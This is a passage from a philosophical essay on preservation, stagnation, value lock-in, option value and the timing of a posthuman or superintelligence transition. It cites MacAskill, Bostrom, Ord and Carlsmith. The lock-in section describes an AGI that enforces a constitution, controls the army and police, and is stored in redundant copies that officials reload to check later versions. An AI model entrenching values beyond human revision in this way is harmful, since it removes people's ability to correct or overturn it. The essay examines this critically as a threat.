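Also, a stall is a problem only if the change is worth making. The purpose of preservation is to block bad changes, and someone who thinks posthumans would be a disaster would see a stall as a success. So the claim that too much preservation can stall a transition does not show that the transition should happen. It matters mainly to people who think some radical changes would be good and also hope to keep the old things.

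### People who never leave

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Francis Fukuyama makes a similar point about whole societies in *Against Life Extension*, published in Persuasion. He argues that most people settle their basic outlook by early adulthood, so societies would adapt more slowly if generations replaced each other more slowly.

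William MacAskill gives an extreme example of this worry in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate him very closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is a fairly good test of Planck's remark. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The researchers used software that compares the content of articles to mark out 3,076 narrow subfields in which these stars had recently worked. They compared each subfield with similar ones whose stars were still alive, 31,142 in all, matching them on such things as the star's age and the citations to a key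 paper. If activity changed in the subfields where a star had died but not in the matched ones, the death was probably the cause.

Papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by people who had never worked with the stars rose by about 9 per cent, and within five years this rise had offset the fall. The new work was unusually influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited quarter barely changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and had not competed directly with the stars. They worked on the subfield's central questions, but with more recent ideas.

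Few of the stars had formal power to exclude outsiders. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to put outsiders off. The rise was larger where the star had been especially prominent. It seems to have been smaller where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, though this is only a correlation.

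This is good evidence that people who stay can hold back newcomers, but not that science would stagnate without death. The newcomers did not write more papers overall, because they moved effort from other subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published version they decline to draw policy conclusions. They point out that a dominant figure may help a young field by giving it shared methods, and that the hope of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks. They also warn against applying the results to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, and there is even less reason to apply them to politics or art.

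It is hard to say whether unageing scientists would be more of an obstacle or less. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and an unageing star might stay at that stage of her career for ever. But she might also get bored over the centuries and take up something else. One reader of a post on life extension, discussed below, suggested that old people may resist new ideas partly because their memory and creativity decline, and a cure for ageing might prevent that decline.

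Rulers are a more frightening case than professors. Wiblin and Harris (2018) raised it in an interview, *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Sandberg, who studies future technologies, had used data on political leaders to estimate that authoritarian rulers, who hold power for about twelve years on average, would last about four years longer if they did not age. Relatively few of them die of natural causes, because ambitious people around them bring most of them down.

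Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the post *Against immortality?*, found this only somewhat reassuring because he worries about exceptional dictators rather than average ones. If 2 per cent of dictators could work out how to hold their countries for a thousand years, that would add about twenty years to the average reign, five times Sandberg's estimate. But the model is based on rulers who all aged, so it could easily miss such a group.

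Death is also an unreliable remedy for stagnation. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a report on a study in the *Journal of Democracy*, explains that a ruler who dies in office has usually kept his followers loyal, and that they have a strong incentive to agree on a successor who will protect their privileges. A star scientist's collaborators may similarly protect her ideas after she dies, so a society can stall even if all its members die after a normal lifespan.

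### A veto for every holder

Stalling does not require anyone powerful. It can happen because a great many people each have a little power to refuse.

Suppose a change needs the consent of fifty communities, each of which protects something worth keeping. None is unreasonable or especially conservative, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all fifty agree is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. With a hundred communities, it is about 0.6 per cent.

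Compensation may not solve the problem. If a project would yield 1,000 and ten holders would each lose 30, the gain could easily cover their losses. But each holder knows that the project will fail without her consent, so each might demand 150, and the demands would add up to more than the project is worth. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this kind of situation a tragedy of the anticommons. He observed that many shops in Moscow stood empty in the early 1990s while street kiosks outside were full of goods, because too many bodies held rights over each shop and any of them could block its use.

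Value conservatism allows a change when the gain is large enough, so it does not support vetoes of this sort, which block a change however large the gain. A society could therefore be far more conservative than any of its members because of how it combines their objections.

A serious argument for giving holders some power to refuse is that inherited arrangements may contain knowledge nobody can state. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil bitter manioc over several days, which removes cyanide. A sensible reformer could skip most of these steps, since a much shorter procedure makes the food taste fine and chronic poisoning takes years to show. The full procedure protects the cooks even if they don't know the chemistry, so refusing to change it would save lives even though it would look like stubbornness.

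A posthuman transition would disturb thousands of arrangements like this at once, and its planners might understand very few of them. But the argument supports caution more than permanent refusal. It is a reason to try a change on a small scale, keep the old procedure going elsewhere, and watch long enough for harm to appear. Inherited knowledge also suits the conditions in which it developed, so the manioc procedure would be of no use to beings who don't eat.

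### Room and resources

Preserved things can also get in the way just by taking up space and resources. Shiller relied on this when he argued that the resources humans use would support better lives if people devoted them to artificial creatures.

Much longer lifespans are the clearest example of how preservation could stall a transition. The Conversation's *The rich are pouring millions into life extension research* presents social stagnation as the one serious ethical objection to extreme life extension. Longer lives would increase the population, so people would have to have fewer children to avoid overcrowding, and generations would replace each other much more slowly. A stable population of ten billion has room for 125 million births a year if the average lifespan is 80 years, 10 million if it is 1,000 years, and none if nobody dies.

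MacLean (2024) sees no reason to think a society is better if the same amount of life belongs to fewer, longer-lived people. If he is right, the births that a long-lived society gives up are a real loss, and the longer lives don't make up for it. Nebel's object-affecting conservatism implies a different answer, because it gives a claim only to people who already exist. That seems a strong reason not to let anyone die to make room for new people. It is a weaker reason for a society to have no children, since a world without newcomers would lose something even if it wronged nobody.

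Resources need not stay so scarce. MacAskill notes that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too. Even a large reserve on Earth would then use only a tiny fraction of the available resources. Ownership may be the more lasting problem. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. Under a rule of finders keepers, the groups with the most power at the time of settlement would own nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Under either rule, even a thoroughly new kind of expansion would lock in an old distribution of power.

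Preserving a place can even allow something new to develop there. Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, asks at what point in Earth's past it would have become wrong for an alien civilisation to colonise the planet. Colonists who arrived two billion years ago would have found only microbes and might have thought that losing them mattered little, but they would probably have prevented humans from evolving.

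The same example shows how demanding this kind of preservation could be. If a spacefaring civilisation must not settle any planet where life exists or might someday arise, it may have few places to go. Crawford also raises the opposite possibility, that living things have a duty to spread life to places that lack it.

### Records and attention

Friedrich Nietzsche's essay *On the Use and Abuse of History for Life* (1874) argues that every individual, people and culture has a limit beyond which more history does harm. The limit depends on their "plastic power", the capacity to absorb the past and grow in one's own way. The essay begins with grazing cattle, which forget each moment as it passes and so are neither melancholy nor bored. Nietzsche did not think people should live like that, but he compared a person who could forget nothing to someone forced to go without sleep.

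Nietzsche distinguished three kinds of history by what people want from them. Monumental history gives great examples to people who want to act, but it can also serve those who would rather admire dead heroes than put up with living ones. In antiquarian history, people preserve and revere the place they come from. This makes ordinary lives feel rooted, but when it goes wrong, people treat everything old as equally precious and everything new as suspect. Nietzsche complained that it can preserve life but not create it. In critical history, people judge parts of the past and break with them so that they can live. He considered this dangerous too, because people who condemn their ancestors' errors are still products of those errors.

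Heritage scholars have found something like his antiquarian problem in modern institutions. Rodney Harrison describes a crisis of accumulation, in which the definition of heritage keeps widening and official lists keep growing, while their keepers almost never remove anything. By 2025, UNESCO's World Heritage List had more than 1,200 sites, and the organisation had removed only three since it began the list in the 1970s. Harrison worries that societies that never choose what to forget may end up with so much heritage that none of it means very much, and he recommends regular review.

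Cornelius Holtorf thinks much of the resistance to this comes from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. He argues that each generation creates more heritage, partly in response to what has gone, so heritage is not a fixed stock that can only shrink. Caitlin DeSilvey explores a practical alternative in *Curated Decay* (2017). One of her cases is the harbour at Mullion in Cornwall, where storms keep damaging the walls and the National Trust expects to stop rebuilding them one day. DeSilvey suggests that people can attend to such a place as it decays, and value what happens to it, without trying to keep it in one state.

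The effect of preservation on a transition depends on whether people have to look at what they keep. Someone who reads a book a week for a century will read about 5,200. If each century added 500 books to everyone's required reading, after a thousand years the list would fill almost all of that person's reading time, leaving little for anything recent. If the same books sat in a library and nobody had to read them, they would take up shelf space but do little harm. Posthumans might read a thousand times faster than humans do, but they would presumably also write faster, so the required reading could grow faster too.

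The fear behind this route is that a civilisation would do nothing but look after its past. Fukuyama predicted that the end of ideological conflict would leave neither art nor philosophy, only "the perpetual caretaking of the museum of human history". Crawford quotes this with some alarm and proposes interstellar exploration as the remedy. Following John Locke, he holds that all ideas ultimately come from perceiving the world and reflecting on what one perceives, so people have to discover anything genuinely new because they cannot imagine it. He thinks that without new observations, even a civilisation that filled the solar system would eventually exhaust its old ones.

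This vividly describes what a society would lose through stasis, but it gives little reason to blame preservation. On Crawford's account, stagnation comes from a shortage of new experience. A society could preserve every temple on Earth and still avoid stagnation by sending out starships, and demolishing the temples would not stop a society that stayed at home from running out of ideas. His premise also seems too strong, since mathematicians keep making discoveries without any information from other stars.

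### Institutions that outlast their reasons

In the cases so far, a stalled civilisation could start moving again. The shops in Moscow, for example, eventually opened. Institutions that enforce inherited values could make a stall permanent.

MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if:

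- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run; and
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, because only a much smaller set of possibilities still has a non-trivial probability.

They apply the same idea to values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors who might once have adopted many different values become very unlikely to adopt any outside a much narrower range.

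This definition of lock-in depends on uncertainty rather than lack of change, so lock-in and stalling can each occur without the other. For example, a society that repeats the same cycle of boom and collapse forever is locked in, although it is always changing. If a society instead farms for a thousand years and still has every option available afterwards, it has stalled without being locked in.

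MacAskill doesn't think the constant upheaval of past centuries is much evidence that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. People who wanted to control the future have so far failed because they died, could not determine what their successors would value, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. He thinks technology could remove each of these limits.

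MacAskill's most detailed example is a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. A dominant government could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then give the system control of the army and police, or build military and police machines that obey the constitution. It would store copies of the system in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Later versions might drift as they learned, so officials could periodically reload the original and have it check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, and it could give the dead the authority over the living that Jefferson denied them.

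Values could also persist without a constitution. If a generation can choose what its successors will want, it can produce citizens who sincerely approve of the regime and need no watching. Even without a dictator, ordinary parents and companies might each make new beings who share the moral opinions of the day. Moral progress would then stop if it depends on newcomers who are free to think differently. People could also lock in their own values. A zealot might make her faith immune to evidence, or make herself want to obey her teacher and want never to lose that desire. Social pressure could lead moderate people to do the same with whatever views their community considers respectable.

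Lock-in can happen in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone had the technology to rule for ever.

Yet most of the technologies on his list involve radical change rather than preservation. Nobody could design successors to order without new kinds of minds. If Baum and Owe's genie were asked to fill the cosmos with one kind of happiness, it would lock in the future more thoroughly than any effort to preserve the past. The values locked in may be inherited, but they could equally be only a few years old.

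MacAskill's historical examples support the same conclusion. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia. These regimes entrenched their values by destroying the alternatives. Protecting the Cathars would have preserved something old while keeping the future more open.

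So the objection to durable institutions is to enforcement without any means of revision, whoever is responsible for it. People may still be tempted to accept such enforcement because, as MacAskill observes, leaving values open can seem reckless, since a fascist regime might one day take over. A commitment that expired unless people renewed it would at least limit the damage of a bad choice.

### Keeping people without keeping their power

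Except where room is limited, these ways of stalling depend on the power people have over each other, not on the mere continued existence of someone or something. An old scientist does not hold back her field just by staying alive. The preservationist can therefore answer much of the charge by separating a person's survival from her power.

The arguments for preserving people support this separation. Cohen's conservative cherishes a person as the particular person she is, which is no reason to keep her in charge of a grants committee, since she will still exist after her term ends. She may mind losing the position very much, as Danaher's surgeons would mind losing their work, and this deserves some weight. But people already accept such losses when they retire or lose an election, and nobody regards an election defeat as a kind of death. Copies are an even easier case. If Stalin had become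 an upload, keeping him alive would have required at most one copy of him, and it would not have required letting his copies fill the Politburo.

Some evidence suggests that institutions can produce turnover without anyone dying. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Democratic leaders have also benefited from better medicine, but he argues that democratic institutions keep their average age steady by forcing regular changes of leader.

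Regular turnover may also prevent violence. In *Alternation through Death*, Magni Berton and Panel studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion against dictators was less likely when the dictator was older. They argue that opponents can wait for an old dictator to die. In democracies, where opponents can wait for the next election, the leader's age did not reduce the risk. Opponents of an unageing dictator would have no such reason to wait. They might overthrow him sooner than anyone would today, but many people would probably die in the process.

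Sandberg proposes term limits for jobs in general, with a maximum of perhaps a century. He also suspects that people become rigid because of their position as much as their age. In the same interview, Robert Wiblin recalls a British study in which people's political views were changeable in youth, stable in middle age and changeable again after retirement, apparently not because of dementia. Sandberg suggests that people in work have interests and an identity to protect, which retirement frees them to reconsider. If so, moving long-lived people out of their posts might also lead them to change their minds.

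Other kinds of power are harder to take away than a job. Money invested at a real return of 2 per cent grows about 400-million-fold in a thousand years, so £1,000 would become roughly £400 billion. Few fortunes would last that long, but a society of unageing people could hardly rely on inheritance to break them up. It would need taxes on old wealth, or fixed-term leases on land and star systems.

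Voting is a harder problem. If nobody died and births added 0.1 per cent to the population each year, the people alive at the start would remain a majority for almost 700 years. Taking their votes away would make them second-class citizens in a society they had built, which is close to the treatment that preservationists fear from posthumans. Giving newcomers extra seats, or letting them govern their own communities, would be less insulting but still somewhat unfair.

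Reputation is the hardest to limit, and the study of scientists' deaths weakens the preservationist's answer. Those stars kept outsiders away with almost no formal power, so a term limit on committee seats would have changed very little. A society might reserve money for people new to a field, judge work without knowing who wrote it, or encourage its great figures to move on every few decades. These measures might work, but Azoulay and colleagues studied stars who died, and death is a more complete departure than a move to another department.

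People also cannot survive safely with no power at all. A person who could not refuse surgery or own a home would live only as long as others allowed. Cultures need power too. By Patten's test, a civilisation that kept a culture but took away its schools would preserve only the culture's outward appearance.

Preservation therefore requires power over one's own life and the upbringing of one's own children, within limits that protect the children's freedom to leave, but not power over what other people become. A woman who refuses enhancement is entitled to have her refusal respected, but not to veto her neighbour's decision to accept it. This removes many of the vetoes that could stall a transition, though not all of them. If enhanced neighbours bought all the farmland, or if every employer began to require a posthuman memory, their choices would affect her whether or not she had agreed, and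 she would have a fair claim to some say in the terms.

The separation also has to happen in the right order, with term limits on jobs in place before immortality becomes available. In a reply to readers of *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt guesses that an ideal society would have immortality, but leans very tentatively against thinking it would improve our current one. He likes the idea of term limits but doubts anyone would adopt them. People who already expected to hold their positions for ever would have little reason to vote for such limits.

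## Does keeping the future open mean waiting, and what does waiting cost?

If term limits have to be in place before anyone becomes immortal, someone may have to delay immortality. Many people who want to keep the future open would also advise delaying the whole transition, because a civilisation that waits can still change later but can't bring back people and cultures once it has replaced them. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this is a good reason to wait, and it is not clear that a posthuman transition meets their conditions.

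### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice available until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) applied the idea to wild land that could be developed. The owner chooses now whether to preserve or develop the land. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land, she can choose again later, after learning what each use will then be worth.

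A simple cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of preserving land with the average value of developing it and picks the higher. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of analysts, himself included, did this. The method wrongly treats preservation as permanent, because an owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later.

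Fisher defines option value as

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the later values of preserving and developing, and E is the average over the possibilities, weighted by probability. The left-hand term is what the owner can expect if she finds out before choosing, and the right-hand term is what she can expect if she commits herself today. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

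Here is an invented case to illustrate the definition. A society's present way of life is worth 50. Converting to a posthuman one, which nobody could undo, would be worth 100 with a probability of 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The society has three plans:

- Keeping the present for ever is worth 50.
- Converting now is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60.
- Waiting, learning the truth and then choosing is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, minus the cost of delay, *c*.

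The option value is 80 − 60 = 20, so the society should wait if the delay loses it less than 20. It will probably still convert in the end, but waiting keeps it from giving up 50 for nothing in four cases out of ten.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that this benefit arises only where uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn occur together. The same invented case, with a delay that costs 5, shows what happens when one of them is weak or missing:

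| Situation | Converting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 60 | 75 |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 60 | 55 |
| Waiting produces a verdict that is right 80 per cent of the time | 60 | 65 |
| Waiting reveals the truth, but people could also undo a failed conversion and get back 40 of the original 50 | 76 | 75 |

A fallible verdict reduces the option value from 20 to 10, and a verdict that was right only 60 per cent of the time would reduce it to zero. When people can undo most of the damage, converting now becomes slightly better than waiting, because they can find out by trying.

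For a posthuman transition, learning is probably the hardest condition to meet. People might learn a good deal about brains and artificial minds from research before anybody commits. But they may be unable to learn what posthuman life is like until somebody lives it, just as the tribe in Bostrom's valley could not discover what lay beyond the ridge by staying at home. In that case, a small trial would be better than a general delay. Suppose a tenth of the society converts now and everyone else learns the truth from the results. If value is proportional to the number of people, this plan is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78 before subtracting any loss from delay, while waiting in ignorance is worth 60.

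Option value and Cohen's view give different reasons for preservation. Option value gives existing things no special claim, and it stops being a reason to preserve them once the society learns that the change would be better. A value conservative can accept both reasons. If she counts an extra loss of 10 whenever the old way of life ends, converting now is worth 50 to her and waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74. She therefore gains 24 by waiting, compared with 20 without that extra loss.

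There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. The same could easily be true of preserving human ways of life. If one person thinks they are worth ten times as much as another does, agreeing to wait will settle little of that disagreement.

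### When waiting closes options

The invented society could always convert later, but a real one might lose the chance. Suppose that waiting makes present arrangements permanent with probability *q*, perhaps because officials who never age refuse to give up their powers. Waiting is then worth 50 with probability *q* and 80 otherwise, minus *c*, or 80 − 30*q* − *c* on average. If *c* is 5, waiting is better than converting now only if *q* is below one half. If the verdict that waiting produces is right only 80 per cent of the time, *q* must be below one quarter.

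So a society can reasonably accept some risk of entrenchment, but the less likely it is to learn, the less risk it can accept. A long pause with no serious research, run by people who benefit if it continues, would be a poor way to keep the future open.

Climate policy poses a similar problem. The OECD points out that money spent on controlling warming may be impossible to recover if the spending proves unnecessary, but the warming that happens while governments wait may also be irreversible. Advice to avoid irreversible steps doesn't help when every course of action includes one.

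A forum post called *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree and that delay can mean missing an opportunity. For example, if a civilisation spends thirty years deciding whether to teach children a language that has only ten elderly speakers, those speakers will probably die before they can pass it on.

### Measuring the cost of a year

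So far, *c* has been an unspecified number. People who try to estimate it use at least three measures, which lead to very different conclusions about how long to wait.

The most familiar measure is how many living people die while we wait. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts this at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He expects that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease but might also kill everyone. He thinks building it is more like a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make.

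His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everybody therefore raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for *x* below about 97 per cent.

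That comparison leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the technology is safer. Bostrom's next model includes it, and the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best delay is zero.

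With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives the following delays:

- If safety work removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.
- If it removes 10 per cent a year, they should wait about nine years.
- If it removes 50 per cent a year, they should wait about four years, by which time most of the work is done.

In the middle case, people launch with a risk of nearly 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower that risk by about two percentage points, which is no longer enough to make up for the deaths that would occur in the meantime.

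These delays are probably too short, even if one accepts Bostrom's approach. The model converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The real rate is under 0.8 per cent because so many people are young, so fewer people would die during a short delay than in the model. Using the real rate in the formula would lengthen the nine-year delay to about twenty years. The right answer is between the two, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

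Bostrom also considers the possibility that safety work may go much faster once researchers have the finished system. This favours moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the delay further. Olle Häggström is 58, which puts him in a group with more to gain, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

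The answer depends heavily on ageing. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90 per cent without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years, because this would lead to fewer extra deaths than waiting ten years at present rates. That gives preservationists a reason to want anti-ageing medicine early and everything else late. But the medicine would also produce officials who don't age and could make a pause permanent, so it would lower *c* at the risk of raising *q*.

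Another measure counts lives that could have existed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives a mature civilisation could support with the roughly 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it used their energy to run human-like minds on computers, each century of delay would mean about 10³⁸ fewer lives. If it supported only biological humans, about ten billion per star, each century would still mean about 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

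Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, even though those figures seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades uses up a minute part of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is one per cent of that period.

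The remaining measure is the share of the universe still within reach. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, distant galaxies continually pass beyond the range of anything sent from Earth, including light. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that about three of some 20 billion reachable galaxies are lost this way every year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of them, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our own Local Group would remain within reach. If cosmologists are wrong about the acceleration, these limits may not apply.

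Ord thinks the proportion lost matters more than the absolute amount. Each year of delay loses about one part in five billion, so it is worthwhile if it brings even that small a proportional improvement in the speed of spacecraft, the chance of surviving to launch them or the quality of what people eventually build. In *The Precipice* (2020), he uses the same figure to reject a "grand strategy of haste".

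| What a year of delay costs | Amount | Share of what is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | About 62 million | About 1 in 130 |
| Possible lives forgone | About 10³⁶ digital or 10²¹ biological lives | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Reachable galaxies lost | About 3 | About 1 in 5 billion |

Suppose that an extra year of preparation would raise the chance of a good transition by a tenth of a percentage point, that a bad transition would kill everyone, and that a good one would end ageing. The extra year would save eight million of the world's eight billion people on average, but 62 million would die during that year. Someone who counts only existing people should therefore refuse the delay. The same delay is overwhelmingly worthwhile if value is measured by possible lives or reachable galaxies.

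This disagreement is about whose interests count, so better data would not resolve it. On Nebel's object-affecting view, merely possible people have no claim to exist, so the 10³⁶ lives give no claim-based reason to hurry or to be careful. Bostrom says that a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist but not about creating more, has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age first. In his 2026 paper, he takes that perspective for people already alive and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

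None of these measures includes existing value as Cohen understood it. While a civilisation waits, species die out and languages lose their last speakers, and a value conservative should count these losses against waiting. She may still prefer to wait, since a badly planned transition could destroy many more species and languages at once. But she can't assume that a pause preserves the present, because much of it will disappear without active protection.

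### Proposals for an interim state

If learning is the main reason to wait, a civilisation should arrange its pause so that people learn. Ord and MacAskill have promoted the idea of a "long reflection". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate the good life to work out what the most flourishing society would be.

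MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his more general term for a state in which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would be like. A teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education will keep her options open. He thinks a society can similarly identify things that would be useful whatever it later decides to do, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

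*Viatopia* contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but most past utopias look dreadful to later generations. "Protopians" deal with the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and the solutions conflict. One of MacAskill's examples of such a conflict is whether to hurry for the sake of cures or slow down for the sake of wisdom.

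His provisional list of further conditions includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and making the arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The last condition is in tension with the first, because the arrangements must resist a would-be dictator but give way once people have good reason to move on, and an institution may struggle to tell these cases apart. Prohibiting posthumans would make the problem worse, since it would exclude from the debate the only beings who know first-hand what posthuman life is like.

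One way to ease this conflict is to give major decisions an end date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that important new laws and institutions should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. This is a milder version of Jefferson's nineteen-year rule. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, which would suit a society whose members think at very different speeds. Twenty calendar years would feel like 20,000 to minds running a thousand times faster than ours.

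MacAskill's best example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive ones started five years later, and those took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks such terms are especially suitable when people do not yet know enough to choose well, as with the rights of AIs or the ownership of space resources.

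Intelsat's members could renegotiate their shares of the satellite network, but if a pause on posthumans lapsed with nothing to replace it, whoever acted first could make an irreversible choice for everyone. An end date keeps a pause from becoming permanent, but doesn't by itself prevent a premature change. The parties would need to agree in advance what happens when the pause ends, for instance that small trials may begin while larger ones still need approval.

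### Would the pause ever end?

People may also keep renewing a temporary measure for ever. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban this way without anyone intending it. He compares people in this situation to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. When the date set for ending the moratorium arrives, they decide to wait, and they do the same at the next date.

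This can happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time. The people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good reason to wait a few decades. After those decades, another healthy, middle-aged group has replaced them. In the invented case, each postponement loses only 5 and looks reasonable by itself, but after four of them the society has lost 20, the whole option value. If it has learned nothing by then, it would have done better to convert at the start.

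The danger of endless delay depends on who can restart development. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such a delay where several independent groups could go ahead. For example, if a leading developer slows down, its pause ends when its rivals catch up. A strictly enforced international prohibition could last much longer, since nobody would be free to continue outside it. Making a pause easier to end reduces the danger of endless delay, but a pause that any impatient group can end may not last long enough for anyone to learn much.

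Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which removing a risk of extinction is the worse choice. In the example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If extinction counts as 0 and a free future as 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has a value of 0.95. Someone who always minimised the risk of catastrophe would still accept it.

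The numbers are invented, and a higher risk of extinction would reverse the conclusion. But the example corrects the simple lesson that many readers took from *Astronomical Waste*. Ten million years of delay may be a small loss for one percentage point of safety if the later future remains as good as it would have been without the delay. The loss is much larger if the institutions that provide the safety also narrow what can follow.

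A defensible pause would therefore have a stated purpose, research that could answer the question behind it, and independent groups able to argue for ending it. It should also be easier to end than to renew. Otherwise it will tend to continue through inertia after most people have stopped believing in it.

### How far may predecessors shape their successors' values?

The calculation of option value also assumes that the people who choose later will judge by the same standard as the people who waited, but they might not. If their aims had nothing to do with ours, and they were equally likely to keep or convert whatever the truth, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55 by our standard, which is less than converting now, even before subtracting the cost of delay.

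So predecessors have a motive to shape what their successors will want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how far that motive can go in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of essays about how agents with different values should treat each other and share power. In a lecture on the series at Stanford in October 2024, Carlsmith reconstructed an outlook that he associates especially with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. He calls it "deep atheism", a mistrust of both nature and intelligence, and it leads to a wish for control:

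1. Nature is indifferent, so nothing guarantees that events will turn out well if people leave them alone.
2. Intelligent beings do not come to share the same values as they get cleverer. A being that cared only about paperclips would reflect carefully on what counts as a paperclip, and would not start helping the poor.
3. Values are fragile. Two people with slightly different values may agree about most ordinary choices, but if each could rearrange all the matter in the universe, their ideal arrangements might have very little in common.
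4. So anyone who wants a good future has to make sure that agents with her own values control it.

Carlsmith says that he has given no tight argument for the fragility of values. He also points out that the reasoning is not limited to AIs. If tiny differences in values are dangerous, a person has grounds to fear a superintelligent version of her best friend or her mother. A generation that accepted the whole argument could not trust its own children with the future, and would have reason to lock in its values as soon as it could.

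That consequence is a strong reason not to use the argument as a guide to succession. Most people think the future can go well under descendants who disagree with them about many things. They may hope that reflection will bring people's values closer together, or they may value their descendants' freedom for its own sake. The second reason would hold even if values never converged. It also means that a free choice by successors can have worth that our calculation of 55 left out.

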